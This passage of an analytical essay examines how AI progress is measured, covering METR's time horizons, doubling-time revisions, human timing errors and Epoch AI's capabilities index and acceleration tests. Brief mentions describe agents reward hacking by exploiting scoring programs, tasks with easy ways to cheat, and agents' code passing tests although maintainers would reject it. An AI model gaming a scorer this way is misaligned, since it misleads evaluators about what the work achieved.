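| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

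To measure human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, and on the largest group of tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where it has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

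An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. They also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish.

The next step is to fit a curve to all of the agent's results. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

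P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where h and β are the two numbers to estimate. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which implies that β is about 0.6. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

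The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths are the time people need for the tasks, not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

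Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons,

log₂ h = a + b · d,

where d is the release date in days. Every doubling of h adds 1 to the left side, so the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 0.0051 per day, for example, means a doubling time of 196 days.

The logistic curve is a convenient choice that probably has little effect on the trend. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves also produce exponential growth in the horizons.

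### The rate depends on the period and the tasks

Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR revised the tasks and recalculated the trend. It gave these doubling times:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
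| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its previous estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods. But the revision also shortened the two recent doubling times by about a fifth without any change in the models.

Over a year, a 109-day doubling time multiplies horizons by about 10, and an 89-day doubling time multiplies them by 17. Starting from 12 hours, the first rate gives about 120 hours and the second gives over 200.

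In November 2026 METR published new estimates on a harder task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days) and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. The doubling time is longer than January's 89 days, but this isn't good evidence of a slowdown because METR had added much longer tasks in between.

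For the same reason, the new horizons don't belong on the same trend line as the old ones. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, over twice METR's figure of 3.6 months. At METR's rate, the leading model nine months earlier should have had a horizon of about 5 hours on the new tasks. So either the new tasks give lower horizons for the same model, or Opus 4.6 was well above the trend.

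This also makes it hard to score old forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls predicting early in 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. A month later, Opus 4.6's result made that look much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from tasks that weren't in the suite when the researcher made the forecast.

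*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so no such slowdown is visible yet.

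### How new tasks steepened the line

METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks at least eight hours long rose from 14 to 31.

The estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 rose:

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
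| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Doubling time | 188 days | 148 days |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 877 days apart, and neither model changed between the original and revised estimates. Lowering GPT-4's time horizon by 35% added 0.63 doublings between them, and raising GPT-5's by 55% added another 0.63. Because a logarithmic axis shows ratios, the two revisions steepened the line equally, even though GPT-4's horizon fell by less than two minutes and GPT-5's rose by more than an hour.

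GPT-4 came out too early to affect the trend since 2024, but GPT-4o, from May 2024, had its horizon revised similarly, from 9.2 minutes on the original tasks to about 5 minutes on the new ones. The doubling time calculated from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is 115 days on the original tasks and 83 days on the new ones.

METR had also moved to different testing software, which could have caused some of the change. To check, it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The differences were larger on the original tasks, where GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. METR still attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

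METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new set and 165 days on the old one. Neither figure can be treated as the true rate for software work in general, because nobody has defined the full population of work that the two sets are supposed to represent.

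The new figure of 131 days lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak evidence that the two estimates agree. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. As METR notes, the two sets share many tasks, so the estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests.

Before the revision, the trend had looked less sensitive to such choices. The blog version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* describes a test of how different sources of error affect the predicted date at which horizons reach one month of work. The researchers randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source and found that the date was not especially sensitive to the choice of tasks or models. This test accounts for different samples of the same kind of task, but the tasks METR added in January were of a somewhat different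 kind.

Switching to the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, a larger change of tasks, had a larger effect. The doubling time there was under three months, compared with seven months on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the people who estimated the difficulty of the repairs may have underestimated how long the easier ones take someone unfamiliar with the code. That would make the estimated time horizons of older, weaker models too short and the trend line too steep.

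### Two models released on one day

A doubling time calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. METR currently estimates a horizon of 3.38 hours for GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 11.98 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with a horizon of 5.83 hours, both came out 182 days later, on 5 February 2026. The doubling time from GPT-5 is therefore about 100 days if calculated with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 231 days if calculated with GPT-5.3-Codex.

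| Last model | Horizon | Ratio to GPT-5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.98 hours | 3.54 | 1.83 | 100 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.83 hours | 1.72 | 0.79 | 231 days |

The two calculations differ only in which company's model comes last. The first gives a doubling time close to METR's figure since 2024, and the second gives one longer than the average since 2019.

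Opus 4.6 is the right endpoint for measuring the frontier because it had the longer horizon. But the starting point, GPT-5, is an OpenAI model, so that calculation combines OpenAI's progress with Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on that day. Using GPT-5.3-Codex as the endpoint measures OpenAI's progress alone and gives a doubling time of 231 days. Anthropic's models appear to have improved faster. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out only two and a half months before Opus 4.6, so the doubling time between them is about two months.

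The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours. With GPT-5 fixed at 3.38 hours, the lower end gives a doubling time of 322 days and the upper end gives 42 days. This spread somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the suite contained unusually easy long tasks, both horizons would be too high, and part of the error would cancel out in their ratio.

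In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had also affected this comparison. The mistake was in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. GPT-5's January estimate of 214 minutes (3.57 hours) is about 5% above the current one. If the correction shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 20%, the earlier estimate was about 15 hours and the doubling time from GPT-5 was 88 days, so the correction added 12 days to the doubling time.

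METR's published rates are more stable than these examples because a regression uses all the record-setting models. However, in January METR recalculated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had originally measured, and only 11 of those had set records. With so few models, a single one near the end of the series can still change the slope noticeably.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each task's human completion time were known exactly, even when it comes from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed those times to vary, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

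The horizons themselves changed far more. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual professionals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12 hours could then be 5 hours or 28. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28–47%. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished it, so counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are.

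Such errors need not change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks, but lacks the data to test this. If so, the hard tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times. METR's horizons for recent models would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's.

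Task times can differ by even more than a factor of 2.3 depending on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. Agents' results on those problems fitted the trend only when task length was based on the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take someone who knows the software between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

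Even if human times were measured perfectly, METR's curve would still rely on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, and uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions from many test-takers' answers.

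The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. Fithian's horizon estimates also better predicted results on data left out of the fit.

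Current models are far above the flat range, where longer tasks are barely harder, but recent trend lines start inside it. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025. That is a doubling every 80 days, mostly within the flat range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, entirely above that range, horizons doubled every 89 days. The two rates are similar, but if Fithian is right, each doubling in the second period required more improvement. The models themselves could therefore be improving at a growing pace even if the doubling time stays constant. Epoch AI's tests for acceleration address this possibility more directly.

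The fitted trend is also a weak guide to the future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to the data from METR's revised tasks. They describe past horizons about equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues had found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date), but their comparison used models released up to March 2025 and couldn't rule out every other shape.

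The projected date for a time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, depends on the assumed doubling time. Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to reach that length between late 2028 and early 2031, based on a doubling time of about seven months with some allowance for faster recent growth. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if the doubling time returned to seven months.

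### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the agent can solve and tasks it can't. By late 2025, METR was running short of hard tasks. On the original tasks, it estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. The long tasks METR added in January narrowed the interval, reducing its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

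In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. When an agent solves almost every task, its measured horizon depends on a few very long ones. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

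Adding more long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, and timing two people on every task. This would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the author expects it to cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the tasks could be too short to measure the limits of new agents within a year of the set's completion.

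Switching to the 80% horizon doesn't fully solve this problem. That horizon is shorter and falls where METR has more tasks (Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview), but METR gets it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it is just as good at short tasks as before. Its new successes make the fitted curve fall more gradually with task length, and a flatter curve can drop below 80% sooner.

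METR does not measure every model, which adds to the problem. Each measurement takes at least a week or two, and METR gives priority to models whose results will inform a risk assessment. If it skips a model that would have set a record, the improvement appears only when it measures a later model that performs at least as well, and progress in that period looks slower than it was. METR's list had gaps in the spring of 2026, just as the tasks were becoming too easy, so the older series is least reliable for the months when readers most wanted to know whether growth was continuing.

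### Other kinds of work and tasks that need judgement

The doubling times for software work don't necessarily hold for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling every 20 months. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, agents' pass rates don't fall as human working time increases, so a horizon can't be calculated.

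METR's tasks are less messy than most software jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But scores on both rose at similar rates, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time much. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison didn't cover work whose quality only a person can assess.

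Automatic scores can be too generous. In March 2026 METR examined recent agents' code fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. If that share stayed constant over time, correcting for it would lower every model's score but have less effect on the trend. If agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, the trend in test scores is too steep.

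The November update included several tasks that need judgement. METR wants to know how far AI can take over AI research, the question behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These tasks matter to that question because much of AI research is deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

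Models are improving at the first task. METR rated the evaluation designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using.

One likely reason for the gap between coding and judgement is that developers can train models by reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer. The choice of a research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only months later. METR's time horizons are measured on the kind of task that suits this training best, so they may overstate how quickly models are improving at the rest of a researcher's job.

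There is no comparable trend for judgement yet. Matt Putz, a researcher on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but those ratings have no units, so they don't give a doubling time.

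## Epoch's capabilities index: testing whether progress has sped up

To test whether AI progress has sped up, we need scores on one scale that go back several years. No professional benchmark has them. The Remote Labor Index starts in October 2025, and METR has had to replace tasks that became too easy for agents. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number per model and goes back to early 2023.

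The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 before. There is good evidence that the pace changed in 2024, but the size of the change is much less certain because the earlier rate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.

### How two tests become one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item-response theory to compare models that took different benchmarks. Their method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

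score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. It doesn't use release dates, so the method itself can't create a trend over time.

GPT-5 mini's scores show how two benchmarks can be linked. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the model 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of math contest problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. The formula sets the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds are 1.27 for OTIS Mock AIME and −1.45 for FrontierMath. If α were 0.2 per index point for both benchmarks (an invented value), GPT-5 mini would be 6.3 points above the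 difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and 7.3 points below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath would be about 13.6 points harder.

If an old model was tested only on the contest problems, a new one only on FrontierMath, and both scored 50%, the new model is 13.6 points ahead, even though the two share no test. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, and the fit estimates α for each benchmark.

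Errors in a benchmark can distort the links. The old version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI rescales those scores to set the highest achievable score at 100%. This raises GPT-5 mini's score from 19% to 33% and shrinks the gap in the example from 13.6 points to 9.8.

The scale has no natural units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

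The index needs a continuing supply of new, hard benchmarks to stay accurate at the top of its scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier puts a model's ability at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, but the uncertainty grows to plus or minus 4 because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

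A single index score also can't show that a model is better at some skills than others. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks than their overall index score predicts, and worse on mathematics. If developers concentrate on different skills, their models' scores depend partly on how many of the index's benchmarks test each skill.

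### Four office and freelance benchmarks out of 59

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists four benchmarks that cover office or freelance work: GDPval, APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and The Agent Company, which gives agents office tasks in a simulated firm. Several others test professional software work, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and METR's tasks. The rest range from mathematics and science questions to chess puzzles, common-sense quizzes and story writing. GDPval-AA isn't eligible because it uses Elo ratings, and the method needs scores between 0 and 100%.

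Four of the index's 59 benchmarks, or about 7%, test professional work, but their weight varies by model. A model needs only four benchmark scores to get an index value, and none has to come from a professional benchmark. The published series for GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index include no model older than GPT-4o, released in May 2024. So for 2023, when the slower trend begins, the index is based almost entirely on other kinds of benchmarks.

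For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's best score across all effort settings, so part of the rise comes from newer models using more computation per task.

### How much of the speed-up depends on GPT-4

Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points against 6 uses data from 1 September 2026. It compares reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with all other models. Each group's line goes through the models that set a record within that group. These are ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

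The reasoning line is steeper and starts higher. On the day o1-mini came out, it was 4.7 points above the older models' line, which rises by that much in about nine months.

The difference in height is more robust than the difference in slope. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the following twelve months. As the first point on the line and an unusually high one, GPT-4 flattens the whole trend. Refitting the published scores without it gives this:

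| Non-reasoning models in the fit | Points a year | Reasoning models' pace relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| Without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 times |

The gap in height on o1-mini's release date is 4.9 points, barely changed from before. The reasoning line also depends much less on any single model, since dropping any one of the thirteen changes its slope by less than half a point a year.

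Leaving GPT-4 out isn't clearly right either, because there really was a year in which no model improved on it by much. A better remedy is to start earlier, so that the data include both the jump to GPT-4 and the pause after it. Epoch AI did this in an analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight segments, joined at a bend, to 17 frontier releases and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes give 85%.

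The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes both ratios in the table. The interval for the date of the bend is March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models appeared.

We can't tell from the April date whether reasoning models started the acceleration, even though the timing seems to count against them. Two joined segments can't represent a sudden jump. If we extend the two separate lines from the September 2026 analysis backwards, they meet in early February 2024, so a jump in September would show up as a bend several months earlier.

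The method also produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues, who found a 1.95-fold speed-up with a break in the same month, tested their procedure on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. It still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. It also detected real accelerations, usually within two or three months at moderate noise. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

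Epoch AI's own checks also leave some doubt about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI resampled its set of frontier releases 2,000 times and compared a two-segment line with a single straight line each time, using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two-segment line scored better in 90% of the samples on one measure and in about 80% on the stricter one.

### Eight curves and data held back from the fit

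A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still forecast badly, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit.

It did this for four measures of ability. Two were the capabilities index and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. These were the candidates, with t as time in years:

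| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or segments with one break | At most one change, on a date the fit chooses |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
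| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a fixed date |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, a single line through them means a constant doubling time. The exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

For the capabilities index, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It also dropped observations one at a time to check whether the choice of best curve depended on a single release.

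The capabilities index, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split, a jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, did best across the three. Several of the steadily accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. The shape matters for forecasts because the reasoning split predicts a constant pace from here, while the exponential predicts an ever faster one.

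A single line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three positive results are less independent than they look. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also inputs to the capabilities index. METR's tasks were not part of the capabilities index when it launched, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but they are now listed as inputs.

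The reasoning split may also have benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose its candidates in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had raised scores, and holding data back doesn't remove that advantage. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include the split. Its success also doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the speed-up, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

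None of the eight curves levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a curve that does level off to METR's time horizons, treating progress as two S-shaped waves. The first comes from base models and began to slow just after September 2024. The second comes from reasoning, and the paper projected in February 2026 that it would begin to slow soon. But the paper tests its curve by how closely it fits the data used to draw it, which is a much easier test than Epoch AI's. METR's November figures show no plateau so far, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

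### When frequent releases look like faster progress

GPT-4 led the capabilities index for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The pace of progress depends on the size of the steps as well as their number, so such rapid turnover doesn't by itself show acceleration. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the steps have become smaller. On the September 2026 scores, o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by at least 6 points, and no later release has raised it by more than 3.2. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, so GPT-5 Pro took the lead with a gain of 0.3 points, even though the 90% interval for its score is more than 3 points wide.

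More frequent releases can also make progress look faster when the technology is improving at a constant rate. Suppose the best model that developers can build improves by 12 points a year. With one release a year, the best model on the market is on average six months old and 6 points behind what developers could build. If they switch to a release every two months, the best model on the market is on average one month old and 1 point behind. The best available score gains an extra 5 points during the switch, which makes a trend line through that period steeper.

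A second distortion comes from counting every release equally. A busy year then has more influence on the fitted curve, and on its measured error, than a quiet one. To check for both problems, Epoch AI ran its April test on four versions of the data:

| Version | What enters the fit |
|---|---|
| Frontier releases | One point for each model that beat all earlier ones |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
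| Daily best | One point per day, at the highest score so far |
| Daily interpolated | One point per day, on straight lines joining the records |

The two daily versions differ most when a large gain comes long after the previous record. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 on 7 October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. For 1 November, the daily best is still 150.3, while the interpolated value is 151.9. Interpolation spreads each gain over the time since the last record, so the interpolated values would be the same if several smaller gains along the same path replaced one large gain.

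The main conclusions were the same for all four versions, so the frequency of releases probably doesn't explain the speed-up. Daily points do exaggerate how much data there is, since hundreds of them can come from a handful of models. Epoch AI therefore removed whole blocks of days instead of single days when it tested the stability of its daily results.

A fit to record-setting releases has the opposite weakness when no new records are being set, because it ignores the time since the last one. In the 1 September data, the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, from early June. Claude Opus 5 came closest among later releases, with 161.6. By 1 September the reasoning trend line had reached about 165.2, so the best released model was about ten weeks behind it. That gap is within the normal scatter of the scores, so it doesn't establish a slowdown, but it doesn't support a further speed-up among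 released models either. Counting unreleased models changes this conclusion, according to a METR investigation summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Refitting the index can even change which model holds the record. In June, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. By September, it had refitted the index with new data, and Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

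*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the capabilities index to detect the next acceleration, since the leading AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for a sharp rise in the speed of progress. It warns against updating the baseline as new models arrive, because a gradual acceleration could then go undetected. If progress became 1.5 times faster every year and each year were compared only with the one before, a twofold threshold would never be crossed, even though progress would be about five times as fast after four years.

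### Does the speed-up extend to work that people judge?

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted both, and a program can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. WeirdML V2 gives some support to this concern, because it tests an unusual kind of programming and showed no acceleration. The speed-up may also not extend to work such as legal advice or interior design.

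Naam argues that automatic scoring creates a selection bias, because benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks that a program can score and leave out the messiness of real work. If so, adding more automatically scored benchmarks to the index would make its estimates more precise without making them more representative of professional work.

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software, but these can't show which field is improving faster. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them to the same level as the general index. A version for professional work built the same way would have the same limitation.

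We can't yet tell from the human-judged benchmarks whether the pace of progress on them changed in 2024. GDPval's published series includes only one model from before reasoning models, GPT-4o, and the Remote Labor Index includes none. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, but this isn't evidence of acceleration. Scores on any benchmark climb quickly as models approach its difficulty, even when ability grows at a constant rate. If the capabilities index kept rising at 14 points a year, it gained about 15 points over the same period, and an α of 0.22 in the formula would produce the entire increase.

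Epoch AI's comparison of curves would also work on professional tasks if older models were tested, so that there were several scores from either side of September 2024. GDPval suits this better than the Remote Labor Index, because GPT-4o scored about 13% on GDPval, while most models from 2023 and 2024 would probably score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. An evaluator could run GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if they are still available, in the same scaffold as a few recent models and have professionals grade all the results without knowing which model produced them.

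## Studies that plot many models: how much release date explains

Epoch AI's frontier lines use only record-setting models. Several 2026 papers plot every model their researchers tested, so they show how well release date predicts a model's score even when the model was not the best of its time. Release date accounts for between a quarter and more than three quarters of the variation in scores, depending on the paper. That share depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and it is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

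Three of the papers test agents. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives them business, software and creative tasks. *AVDA* (Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues, 2026) has them write code that detects cyberattacks, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how they behave in a team. Two other papers ask models for a single reply. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses business school cases, and *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) uses factual questions about 116 occupations. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) fits a line to published scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

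| Work tested | Agents? | Models in the trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed professional tasks | Yes | 8 | Correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with strict scoring |
| Attack detection | Yes | 11, all from OpenAI | Correlation of 0.75 |
| Teamwork | Yes | 18 | Best score rose from 19.1 to 82.2 in 14 months |
| Business cases | No | 4, all from OpenAI | 63.9% to 87.2% with partial credit in about two years |
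| Occupational knowledge | No | 15 | 33.3% to 60.3% among OpenAI's models |
| Software repairs | Yes | 14 scores | Odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year |

### From a correlation to a share

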